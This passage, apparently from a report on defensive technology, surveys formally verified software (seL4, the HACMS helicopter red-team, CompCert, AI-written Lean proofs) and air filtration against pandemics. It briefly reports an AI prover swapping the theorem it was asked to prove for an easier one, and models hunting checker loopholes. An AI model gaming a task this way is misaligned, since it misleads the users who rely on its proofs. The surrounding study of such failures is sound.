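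Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that the compiled instructions match the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The team also proved that seL4 stops a program from changing data without permission and, in a suitably configured system, from reading it. These properties are closer to what a user wants than a long technical description of every operation. By then the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. The team still assumed that the hardware, assembly code, startup code and cache management were correct. The proof about reading data also does not cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

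The 2014 paper includes estimates of the work involved.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and methods for the proofs | 9 |
| Specifications, and proof that the C code meets them | 11.5 |
| Proofs about changing and reading data | 4.1 |
| Proof about the compiled instructions | 2 |

Even without the later proofs, verification took about nine times as much work as designing and writing the kernel. The team thought it could verify a similar new kernel in six person-years because the tools already existed, which would bring the total to eight. That is about twice what a standard cost model gives for writing such a kernel in the usual way. The team's estimate is a forecast, not a result from a second project.

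Before verification of seL4's C code began in earnest, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had turned up 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Most of these were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. An earlier stage of the proof had already exposed faults in the design.

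Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to reason about. At 4,900 lines, it is still far too long for most users to read, which is one reason the later security proofs are valuable. A user can understand "no program can change another's data without permission" without knowing how the kernel enforces it.

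### The attack on the helicopter

DARPA wanted to know whether such methods would protect real vehicles from skilled attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program worked on two aircraft. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that all of them could use. Boeing engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Computerworld put the cost of the joint aircraft project at $18 million over four and a half years.

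In 2013 a red team, professional hackers hired to attack the original helicopter, gained enough access to crash it or send it wherever they liked. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, describes how Boeing rebuilt the mission computer, which handled the camera and communication with the ground. The engineers first ran all the old software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into compartments that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. They then replaced the most important parts, including those that decrypt commands and check where they came from, with programs written in a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera kept its ordinary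 Linux software, which everyone expected to contain flaws.

The red team had six weeks to attack the new version and failed to get in. DARPA then gave them root access, the highest level, inside the camera's compartment. They could also read all the code and documentation and intercept all communication with the aircraft. They still couldn't get out of the compartment or interfere with the flight.

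In February 2017 the hackers attacked again while the helicopter was flying over Arizona with people aboard. This time the attack included malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick that somebody had plugged in during maintenance. It compromised some parts of the system, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

This is impressive evidence, since few defenders would give an attacker so much help, but the accounts come from the program's sponsor and participants. The failed attack also shows only that these hackers didn't find a way through in the time they had. The proof is a better reason to believe the compartments hold, and the attack was most useful for testing what the proof didn't cover.

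The proofs covered only part of the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team had proved that the kernel enforces separation, along with parts of the system's configuration, but that its argument for the security of the whole mission computer remained informal. DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment is stronger than that. The network software was ordinary unproved C. The design limited the damage by encrypting the messages that passed through this software, so hackers who took it over could disrupt the traffic but couldn't forge a command.

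The team's analysis of the quadcopter, which had the same basic design, also excluded radio jamming and assumed that the encryption was sound. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the guarantee for the project's autopilot covered only malformed messages. A harmful command in the correct format, sent by someone with the right key, would presumably get through, because checking a message's format can't show whether its content is harmful.

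DARPA tested the quadcopter again in August 2021 by inviting people to attack it at DEF CON, a large hacking convention. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that the kernel had completely withstood their attacks. He was not a neutral judge, and a convention is a weaker test than an attack with six weeks of preparation, but DARPA also says that nobody has yet hacked the system.

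### Flaws at the edges of the proof

Researchers have looked for mistakes in verified software more systematically, and the mistakes they found were outside the proved code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. A compiler whose version gave a different answer from the rest was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced a faulty program without warning.

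One of them was CompCert, a compiler whose central part has a proof of correctness. The researchers found six bugs that made it produce wrong answers, all in the unproved code that first processes a C program. In one case the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert therefore generated invalid instructions, which another tool caught.

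The researchers used about six years of processor time and found no wrong answers caused by the proved part of CompCert. They had designed Csmith mainly to expose bugs in that part of a compiler, and it had found some in every other compiler they tested. The search wasn't complete, because Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, decimal numbers and some other features. But the contrast with the other compilers is hard to explain unless the proof made a large difference. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the code that had been wrong.

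*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. The rules for doing this, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

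| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Tools used for verification | 3 |
| Specifications and related tests | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs were elementary. A Verdi server depended on each user request arriving in one piece and crashed when only part of one arrived. Another bug let a user hide a second command inside a request, which made the server give wrong answers to later requests. Chapar depended on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Two of the bugs in the tools were more worrying because they could lead IronFleet's verification system to approve incorrect programs.

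The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol mistakes. They found none, although they confirmed that mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are too few to show how often verified software fails, but the results agree with those for CompCert. The proofs established what their authors claimed, and the problems came from assumptions about what the proofs did not cover.

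These findings also help defenders decide where to look. The code and specifications at the edges usually came to only a few hundred lines, and the researchers built tests for them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An attacker with a good AI scanner would presumably concentrate on the same lines, so defenders would still have to find and patch flaws there, but that is much less work than repeatedly searching a whole program.

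### The price of a proof

Any change to a verified program can invalidate part of its proof. After each change, the seL4 team runs its proofs through an automatic checker that identifies the parts that no longer work, which people must then repair. How long the repairs take depends more on what the change affects than on how many lines it contains.

Small optimizations took little effort. When the team added an operation that combined several existing ones, programming it took a day and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several months of programming and then one and a half to two person-years of proof work. A new way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

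Verified code therefore tends to fall behind unverified code. In 2014 the verified kernel needed 227 processor cycles to pass a simple message between programs, while the team's fastest unverified version needed 188. The team could have verified the faster version but didn't always think it worth the effort. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, but a company that competes on new features would find the slower pace of change harder to accept.

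In return, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the proved code. Klein and colleagues write that this common type of change "does not occur after the kernel has been verified". If seL4's developers all retired, the kernel would stay as reliable as before, but its users couldn't safely change it without learning to write proofs.

Users of the seL4 kernel couldn't keep the same proved version forever, because processors change. The original proof was for a processor design called ARMv6, and in 2014 the version for the Intel-style processors found in most desktop computers had no proof. Soon after the 2017 flight, seL4 ran on seven processor designs, but the full set of proofs was up to date for only one, ARMv7. The team has since extended the proof about compiled instructions to another design. A buyer needs to check which proofs apply to the processor and settings they plan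 to use before relying on the kernel.

Proving a whole system correct would take far more work. At the team's optimistic estimate of six person-years for a kernel of 8,700 lines, verifying a million lines would take about 690 person-years. That assumes the work grows in proportion to the code, but it may grow faster because a new feature can affect assumptions throughout a program. Researchers in the Verisoft-XT project tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, but gave up and demonstrated some of their methods on a small, simplified version instead.

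HACMS avoided much of this cost by proving the kernel correct and using it to contain everything else. Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, and few of them needed to understand the proofs. The seL4 team claims that people can build secure systems this way for less than the cost of traditional testing. A hospital could perhaps do something similar by putting its medical equipment and web browsers in separate compartments, so that a hacker who took over a browser couldn't reach the equipment. But separation doesn't protect anything the browser is allowed to access. It works best when a system's safety depends on keeping a few parts apart, and much less well when it depends on many large programs behaving correctly.

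These methods have spread, but slowly. DARPA (2025) reports that the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the American government and the defense and commercial industries have adopted them. DARPA has also used them on satellites and self-driving military trucks. CompCert is sold commercially. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones on top of seL4 without modifying it, and completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. This came eight years after the helicopter's flight, and the company still called it an initial integration. By comparison, an older, unverified relative of seL4 was already running in billions of devices by 2014.

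For d/acc, seL4 is close to an ideal defense. It runs without AI, no supplier can switch it off, and its code and proofs are public, so anyone can run the checker on them. People wrote the proofs, and people with the same training can repair them. It shows that software can resist skilled attackers without an AI monitoring it, at least for attacks that separation can contain. But there are very few defenses like it, mainly because few organizations will pay for years of expert work on a program they may soon want to change. In 2014 Klein and colleagues thought that verified software of this size would compete on cost with ordinary software if verification took half as much work as it did then. They expected automation to achieve this in the near future, but AI could not write proofs of any length until several years later.

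## Software proved correct with AI

By 2026 language models could write formal proofs tens of thousands of lines long. Until then, verified software like the seL4 kernel had been rare because expert labor was expensive. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into an ordinary part of software engineering.

If he is right, supporters of d/acc have a strong reply to the objection that AI defenses leave people dependent on AI. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small conventional program checks the proof. After that, the software runs without AI, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

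### An author nobody has to trust

Buterin sets out this reply in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, an essay of May 2026. He expects programmers to tell an AI what they want and leave it to work for several hours in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, because he considers writing proofs too obscure for most people. If the AI makes a false step, through incompetence or malice, the checker rejects the proof, and if the AI gets nowhere, the user loses only time.

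The AI may also prove the wrong statement. Buterin once found that Leanstral, a model trained to write Lean, had replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. A checker can't catch this, because the proof of the easier statement is valid. He therefore wants the user to read the final statement, though not the proof, before relying on the program.

The same method could make programs faster. Programmers stopped writing most software in assembly language decades ago, partly because it was so hard for others to read. Now an AI could write a fast version in assembly for the computer to run and a slower one in a clearer language for people to read, then prove that the two always give the same results.

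This is almost purely build-time use of AI, and it depends little on any one provider. A developer who loses access to one model can give the unfinished work to another, and the same checker will test the result. Buterin has found both Claude and DeepSeek models capable of this work. He finds Leanstral slightly less effective than DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download it, and it runs on his laptop at about 15 tokens a second. However, when *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared AI provers on two sets of test problems, systems built on Claude Code did best, and specialized models that write a whole proof in one go did substantially worse. Losing the best provider would probably slow this work considerably but not stop it.

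### A small core with untrusted edges

Buterin expects AI to produce a great deal of hasty code with more bugs than people are used to. He thinks this is often acceptable, since a program with minor bugs can be better than no program. He would therefore divide software into a "secure core" and insecure edges. Programs at the edges run in sandboxes, isolated environments with only the permissions they need, and the core controls what they can access. The core still protects the user's money and data if a program at the edge fails, but nothing protects them if the core itself fails.

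Developers should therefore keep the core small, shrink it where they can, and use the gains from AI to make it more secure. Buterin's candidates for cores include operating-system kernels, Ethereum, the systems that run internet-connected devices and, at least for less demanding computations, the hardware.

Boeing's rebuilt helicopter already worked this way, with seL4 as the core and ordinary Linux software for the camera. AI could make it possible to prove more of the core than a kernel, at a price more developers can afford. It could also help with the interactions between subsystems. Buterin says the most troublesome bugs often lie there, because each subsystem works by itself and no person can reason about the whole. An end-to-end proof has to cover those interactions.

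He sees proof as one more step in a long improvement in security, to which sandboxes, safer languages and better testing have also contributed much, and he doesn't claim that proof will secure everything. He thinks it works best where a program's goal is much simpler than the program itself, as is often the case in cryptography.

### What Ethereum's developers have proved

Thieves can empty an Ethereum account through a software flaw, and the owner usually can't get the money back. Every transaction runs on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which executes the programs stored on the blockchain. Several teams have written software that implements the EVM, and *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) points out that any bug in the EVM affects everything built on it.

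Developers on the evm-asm project are writing the EVM directly in instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor. They aim to prove that this fast version always behaves the same as a readable version in Lean. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows what they have proved for one instruction, AND, which takes two 256-bit numbers and puts a 1 in each position where both have a 1. The processor handles only 64 bits at a time, so the program splits each number into four pieces and combines the matching pieces.

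The theorem covers every pair of numbers. If they start in the expected places in memory, then after 68 bytes of code run, one of those places contains the result that Lean's own definition of AND gives. The proof handles each of the four pairs separately and then combines the results.

Addition is harder because one piece can overflow into the next, like carrying a 1 in sums on paper. The project's code, which Buterin prints, detects a carry by testing whether the sum of two pieces is smaller than one of them, then adds the carry to the next pair. Addition takes 30 instructions, compared with 17 for AND. Code that omitted a carry would still give correct answers whenever the sum fit in one piece, so ordinary tests could easily miss the mistake.

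Developers still aim to verify the whole Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), but that would prove only that the fast version matches the readable one. Buterin concedes that they might end up with ten provably equivalent EVMs that share a flaw that lets a thief drain every account. He considers this much less likely than such a flaw in one of the versions people use now.

Another project, ArkLib, concerns a different kind of proof. One computer can run a batch of transactions and issue a short proof that the result is correct, which other computers check instead of repeating every transaction. STARKs, one type of these proofs, come from very complicated software, but their guarantee is simple. If a STARK shows that program *P* turned input *x* into output *y*, then either it did or somebody has broken the hash function, the cryptographic building block on which the system rests.

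Lean's *ArkLib* explains that a flaw here could be catastrophic because an attacker could forge a proof of something false. ArkLib's developers are building a library of formal definitions and proofs for the methods these systems use. Buterin describes a fully verified STARK as something the project is still trying to create.

Other teams work on the software between the two projects. Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company, reports that it and the company Succinct verified some of the arithmetic in SP1, a system that produces such proofs for RISC-V programs. They showed, for example, that its addition matches a formal definition of 32-bit addition that wraps around. Their long-term target is to cover all of RISC-V. In an abstract for his talk *Verifying zkEVMs*, Alexander Hicks (2026) of the Ethereum Foundation calls the whole system a "large, complex, and unstable stack" that many teams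 had already worked on for more than a year. Proofs of separate parts are useful, but a thief could still exploit a single gap between them.

### A proof in 27 working days

The best-documented case of an AI-written proof concerns Move, a programming language for handling assets on blockchains. Programs often store references, which record where in memory a piece of data is. If a program keeps a reference to one field of a record and then replaces the whole record, the reference may point to data that no longer exists. A borrow checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that might do this. An attacker might be able to use a flaw in the borrow checker to steal money.

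*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker for Move and a proof that the programs it accepts never misuse references. Co-author Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore produced the proof in Lean with Claude Code. The work took 27 working days and came to about 39,000 lines, including some 23,000 lines of safety proofs and 6,100 lines of tests.

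Nowacki and colleagues say such a project would traditionally take a person-year, while Lean (2026), the organization that develops the language, estimates five to six months. If either estimate is right, Sergey worked about four to nine times as fast as an expert without AI, though nobody repeated the work by hand for comparison. The paper's conjecture that AI cuts an expert's effort by a factor of ten or more is slightly above this range.

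Sergey wrote hardly any of the proof himself. He and the designers of the existing checker had worked out the rules, and he encoded them. Claude then wrote the description of how programs run, the safety theorems and the proofs, while Sergey read outlines and decided which approaches to pursue. Claude handled routine cases reliably. It also suggested most of the 35 conditions that must stay true after every step of a program, though Sergey decided which to keep.

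The AI did much worse when a step needed a new idea. To show that writing through one reference can't invalidate another, it tried to prove that all references in use at the same time are connected, which is false. The proof that worked relies on the old and new values having the same type, and therefore the same fields, so any reference to a field still points to a field that exists.

This argument risked failing for types whose values can take several forms, each with different fields. The model proposed an encoding that didn't solve the problem. Sergey instead gave every value room for the fields of all its possible forms and filled the unused ones with defaults, so no field could disappear. He also had to correct the model repeatedly when it compared two things in the wrong direction.

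None of these errors could have got past Lean's proof checker. Some failed proofs exposed two mistakes in how Sergey and Claude had written the rules in Lean, and one in the design of the borrow checker. The design mistake made the borrow checker reject some valid programs, and the Move team confirmed and fixed it.

The theorem is about a Lean model of the borrow checker, but blockchains will run a separate program. To check whether the two agree, Sergey compared the model's results with those of the real compiler on 156 test programs. He also tested the model's description of how programs run, but on only 31 programs and only by their final outcome. His colleagues ran the new production borrow checker on all 292,141 packages published on the Sui blockchain, and it accepted every one. This shows compatibility more than safety, because the old borrow checker had already accepted them all.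 The model also leaves out some features of Move, including permanent storage.

AI has produced other proofs even faster, though the published accounts give fewer details. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes ten AI agents that built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, while he wrote none of the code. Textbook algorithms are a favorable test because people agreed long ago on what they should do. Move is a better guide to new software, and the expert on that project made every important design decision.

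### A bank that never pays out

An expert can steer a proof only toward a statement that somebody has written down. Suppose the bank in the withdrawal example asks an AI for a program, with a proof, that meets its improved specification. The balance must never fall below zero, the amount must be positive, a successful withdrawal must reduce the balance by exactly what the customer receives, and a refused one must leave it unchanged. The AI could return this:

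```
withdraw(amount):
    refuse
```

The balance never falls below zero because it never changes, and the requirement about successful withdrawals holds because there are none. The proof is short and correct, but the program is useless. The bank forgot to require that a withdrawal succeed whenever the account contains enough money.

Mistakes like this are common even in specifications that experts have published as models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post by Yueyang Feng on Sergey's blog Proofs and Intuitions, describes tests of two benchmarks, collections of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI writes verified programs. The tests showed that 13 of 188 specifications in one benchmark and 18 of 104 in the other were too weak, about 10% altogether. The benchmarks' creators accepted the findings.

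The method needs a few examples of correct behavior. For the bank, one example might be a request for $80 from an account with $100, which should give the customer $80 and leave $20 in the account. The computer first confirms that the specification covers this request and accepts the correct result. It then makes small changes to the result and tests whether the specification accepts those too. The bank's specification should reject refusing the request and leaving $100 in the account, but it accepts this outcome, so the computer reports that the specification is too weak.

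One real example was a specification for finding the last position of a number in a sorted list. The answer should be −1 if the number isn't there. But for a search for 0 in an empty list, the specification also accepted position 0. In Lean, looking past the end of a list of numbers can return a default value of 0, which matched the number being searched for. The specification accepted −2 as well, because it didn't rule out answers below −1.

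One task in the second benchmark was to write numbers in binary. Its specification turned each character into a digit by subtracting the code for "0". In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. The code for "/" is one less than the code for "0", so the specification accepted a slash in place of a zero.

People wrote these specifications, so the 10% measures human error, and an AI might do better or worse. The true rate is probably higher, since random tests miss some errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports a rate of 11.2% for the second benchmark, but that counts 18 faults among all 161 problems, including those that Feng's group couldn't convert for testing. Among the problems tested, the rate was 17%. Benchmark problems are short exercises, and a specification for an online bank would have many more places for errors.

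Errors in a benchmark can also mislead the people who build AI provers. The second benchmark gives credit for a specification only if somebody can prove it equivalent to the reference version. When the reference doesn't match what the problem asked for, an AI can pass only by making the same mistake.

Companies will be tempted to let AI write the specification as well. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, in which a language model drafts a specification with about ten examples, another model reviews it, and random tests check it for weaknesses. Lean Squad, which Don Syme (2026) presents in a post of the same name, goes further by having AI agents study an existing program, decide what it should do and prove that it does so, with almost no human involvement. On three real projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs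 in a drone's autopilot.

The bugs are valuable whoever found them, because engineers can reproduce them. The theorems provide much less assurance if no person has decided whether they cover the right properties. Users then depend on an AI's judgment for the most important decision in the process, even though the program they run contains no AI.

People who can't read Lean can keep some control by checking examples. A bank teller can say whether a customer with $100 should be able to withdraw $80. But neither of the bank's specifications includes who is asking for the money. The function receives only an amount, so testing different amounts won't reveal that a stranger can empty the account, and somebody has to notice that the requester's identity is missing.

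### Reading only the statement

Buterin argues that users who want to trust verified software need to examine only what its developers have proved about it. This means understanding the proved statement and the definitions and assumptions it relies on. Checking only these can save a lot of work. AI Engineer (2026) describes a 32,000-line proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, a claim that takes a few seconds to understand.

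Other statements are much harder to read. Buterin gives one about a digital signature scheme and admits that it is barely readable. It means roughly that if two messages produce different lists of numbers, each list will have a higher number than the other in at least one place. A cryptographer knows this matters because a forger who has seen the signature on one message then lacks the information to sign the other. Most users of the scheme could not tell whether it was the right thing to prove.

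Definitions can mislead even a reader who follows every line. Someone who assumes that subtraction in Lean always means what it meant at school won't see the problem with the slash. In the abstract of his April 2026 talk, *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Ethereum developer Yoichi Hirai recommends comparing the definitions in a proof with what you already know. He suggests starting with programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, since some take tens of thousands of pages to describe.

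A proof's assumptions need the same attention. Buterin discusses a theorem about the messaging program Signal. According to the theorem, anyone who can tell the secret key from random data just by watching two people set up a conversation could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is very hard. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who alters the messages, and it would provide little assurance if somebody solved the problem.

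A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. The safety theorem for Move has 23 preconditions, and if any two conflicted, no program could satisfy them all. Sergey therefore used Lean to confirm that the preconditions held in each of his 31 runtime tests.

Proving software correct does at least make programmers state some of their assumptions. In one example from *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, a program uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number *p*. It gives correct answers for small values but would fail silently near *p*. The programmer couldn't complete the proof without stating that *p* is greater than 65,792, so nobody can accidentally use the program with too small a prime.

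But some tools let developers add assumptions at will. Google engineers are building one, Anneal, for the parts of Rust programs that bypass the language's usual safety rules. According to Lean, these parts account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, and developers usually explain why they are safe only in written comments. Anneal lets an AI state the reasons formally and prove them. Where an operation is too opaque for that, the developer can declare what it does without proof, and every proof that uses the declaration depends on it being true.

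So people can ignore the proof itself, but the rest is not easy, because few people can judge a statement about signatures or memory references. Everyone else would rely on those experts, much as they now rely on the engineers who inspect bridges. For d/acc this is still a great improvement on relying on an AI, since there are many such experts, they can disagree in public, and anybody can hire a second one.

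### Weak points under the proof

A proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs, as IronFleet's verification tools did. The developers of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, keep a public list of critical bugs. Lean's record is better. According to *Lean4Lean*, users never reported a bug in the core of Lean 3 that would let somebody prove a false statement. But Lean 4 has since replaced Lean 3, so whether Lean's core has such a bug is again an open question.

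Independent checkers reduce the risk of accepting a false proof. *Lean4Lean* presents a checker for Lean that is written in Lean, so researchers can prove things about the checker too. AI Engineer also mentions open-source checkers in C++ and Rust. A developer who runs all three will accept a false proof only if all three miss the error, which could still happen if their programmers misunderstood the same rule.

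AI may make flaws in proof checkers such as Lean more important than they used to be. A model that tries thousands of proofs and counts any accepted one as a success is more likely to find a loophole than a mathematician who believes her theorem and has little reason to look for one. Some critics think a superintelligent AI would corrupt even tools like these, but present-day models can get a faulty proof accepted by accident.

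Bugs outside the proof have been more common in practice. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved the result correct, which de Moura says nobody expected to be possible yet. Somebody then used Claude to test the new version, lean-zip, with unusual inputs. In *Formally Verified Code*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) report that 105 million runs turned up two bugs, both in code that the proof didn't cover. Researchers found the same pattern in CompCert and in verified server software, which people had proved correct by hand.

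Buterin lists similar failures. A version of CompCert for another processor printed the instruction "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite answer. In 2025 a partly verified cryptographic library produced different keys on different computers from the same input, because nobody had finished the proofs for one type of processor. He traces such failures to code that developers left unproved and to properties they forgot to specify.

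Hardware can also leak secrets even when the software works perfectly. An attacker a few meters away may be able to work out a secret key by measuring tiny electrical fluctuations over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have tried to prove that devices resist such attacks, but they first have to describe the attacker mathematically. One common description assumes that the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in a circuit. But when the value at one point in a real circuit changes, the signal there can depend on both the old value and the new one, so the attacker can learn more than the description allows.

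Human authors face all of these weaknesses too, so they are not a reason to prefer proofs written by people. But because of them, defenders will have to keep searching the unproved parts of the software for flaws, and they will probably use AI to do it because attackers will be using AI to find the same flaws.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Repairing the proof after each change was one of the main burdens of seL4, and language models are particularly good at such repairs. When Sergey added a new data type to his version of Move, more than 30 files needed changes, but these all followed the same pattern and took one day. A harder extension, for values with several forms, took five days. In his talk *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, Sergey recommends using AI to handle the work of maintaining proofs.

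Microsoft also uses AI to verify parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, and the proofs adapt when programmers rewrite the code. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team is "verifying code faster than we can write it".

zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* quotes a developer whose AI agents propose new Lean theorems and changes to old proofs. He makes 200 to 600 changes a day, often approving them on his phone. People can't read proofs at that speed. The developer relies on automatic tests, which he says "usually" mean that the work is correct, and he expects that he soon won't be needed at all.

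This is less alarming for the proofs than it sounds, because the checker verifies them. The greater danger is that one of those 600 changes alters a definition or weakens a statement, and he approves it along with the rest. A project could guard against this by keeping its main statements and definitions in separate files and requiring a person to approve any change to them.

If the AI then became unavailable, the verified programs would still work, and anyone could still run the checker on the old proofs. But the developers might need to change a program whose proof runs to tens of thousands of lines that no one has studied. They could leave the program as it is, change it without a proof, or learn how the proof works. If Sergey's person-year is a fair estimate, a small team could rebuild a proof like his by hand in several months, but it could not keep up with the pace of changes that AI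 had made possible.

A strict release policy would make the interruption worse in one way. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may use what in a computer system, and *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and AI Collaboration* reports that Amazon releases a new version only if its formal model, proofs and tests are up to date. This keeps the guarantee accurate for each new version. But if nobody at a company with such a policy could repair proofs without AI, the company would have to stop its releases or abandon the policy, perhaps while customers were waiting for an urgent repair.

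Developers can prepare for this. The same slides describe a tool that maps a formal proof's definitions and the steps that depend on one another, because people need help understanding 200,000 lines that an AI wrote. Sergey made the model break its work into small named steps, mainly because it couldn't handle large ones, and found that this also made the proof easier for a person to audit. A small core that rarely changes would need few repairs in any case.

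### Purposes that nobody can write down

Buterin says no proof can show that software is correct in the everyday sense of doing what people want, because people don't fully understand their own intentions and can't enter them into a proof checker. He suggests expressing the same intention in several ways, such as examples, a slow but readable program and lists of properties from different people, and then having the computer check that they all agree. The more independent these versions are, the less likely they are to all leave out the same thing.

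Proving software correct works well for components with a fixed purpose. A compression program, for example, should always give back the original file. If a bank discovers that its specification lets strangers withdraw money, it can add the missing requirement once and keep it. Other components are harder to specify, and Buterin includes among them the rules by which Ethereum's computers agree on a common record. He thinks developers will struggle to state everything they expect of these rules, but bugs have been common enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

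A bank wants its fraud detector to stop payments that customers have been tricked into making, but it can't write a complete definition of a trick. A list of known frauds would leave out new ones, and fraudsters would use the list to design them. The bank could have an AI prove that the detector answers within a second, never changes a balance and delays a payment by at most a day, but not that it recognizes fraud. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker says he likes formal verification but complains that many papers claim substantially too much for it.

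The same limitation applies to the personal AI that Buterin wants people to have as protection against manipulation. Engineers could run it in a verified sandbox that stops it from sending its owner's messages to anyone else, but the owner would still have to decide whether to believe what it says.

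## Air filters, ultraviolet light and genetic surveillance against pandemics

An air filter is simpler than a fraud detector because it doesn't have to distinguish threats from harmless things. It traps particles carrying a virus just as it traps dust, whether or not anyone has seen that virus before. Ventilation, germ-killing lamps and respirators also work against unfamiliar viruses, and they need only electricity or spare parts to keep working.

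Other biological defenses need ongoing analysis. Somebody has to read the genetic material in a city's sewage and decide whether it includes a new virus, and a pocket tester can't detect that virus until its maker updates it. Buterin's plan against pandemics uses both kinds of defense, so how much it relies on AI depends on how much the passive defenses can do by themselves.

### How clean air prevents infection

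People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles of many sizes. Some reach another person within about two meters, while the smallest can float for hours and cross a room. Viruses also spread by touch, but cleaning the air works mainly against the floating particles.

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibers with a fan behind it, returns the same air with nearly all its particles removed. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour, the number of times an hour that a room receives its own volume of clean air. If the air is well mixed, the amount of virus in each cubic meter settles at

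virus breathed out per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour).

Twice as many air changes therefore halve the virus, and a fourfold cut takes four times as many.

Cutting airborne virus fourfold in classrooms would take a lot of equipment. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, describe American classrooms that typically held 247 cubic meters of air and had 3.3 air changes an hour. The researchers put four purifiers in each room, which together added about 2.9 air changes an hour. If the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the air-change rate, it should fall by 47%. A fourfold cut would take about 14 purifiers in every classroom, and somewhat more in practice, because some particles settle or lose their infectivity anyway. In a trial in 30 British primary schools, Noakes, Burridge and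 colleagues (2025), in *Class-ACT*, measured 48% less particulate matter in rooms with HEPA filters, close to the 47% calculated for the American rooms.

People can check ventilation themselves with a carbon dioxide meter. A child breathes out about 0.3 liters of the gas a minute, according to *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026). So in a classroom that meets the American standard of 6.7 liters of outdoor air per second for each person, carbon dioxide should level off about 750 parts per million above the outdoor level. A much higher reading means too little fresh air. The meter can't show whether a filter is working, since filters don't remove carbon dioxide, but a particle counter can.

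Ultraviolet light damages viruses so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can also hurt skin and eyes, so installers keep the light near the ceiling or inside a box with a fan. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometers. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that far-UVC hardly penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so it can shine through an occupied room without acute side effects.

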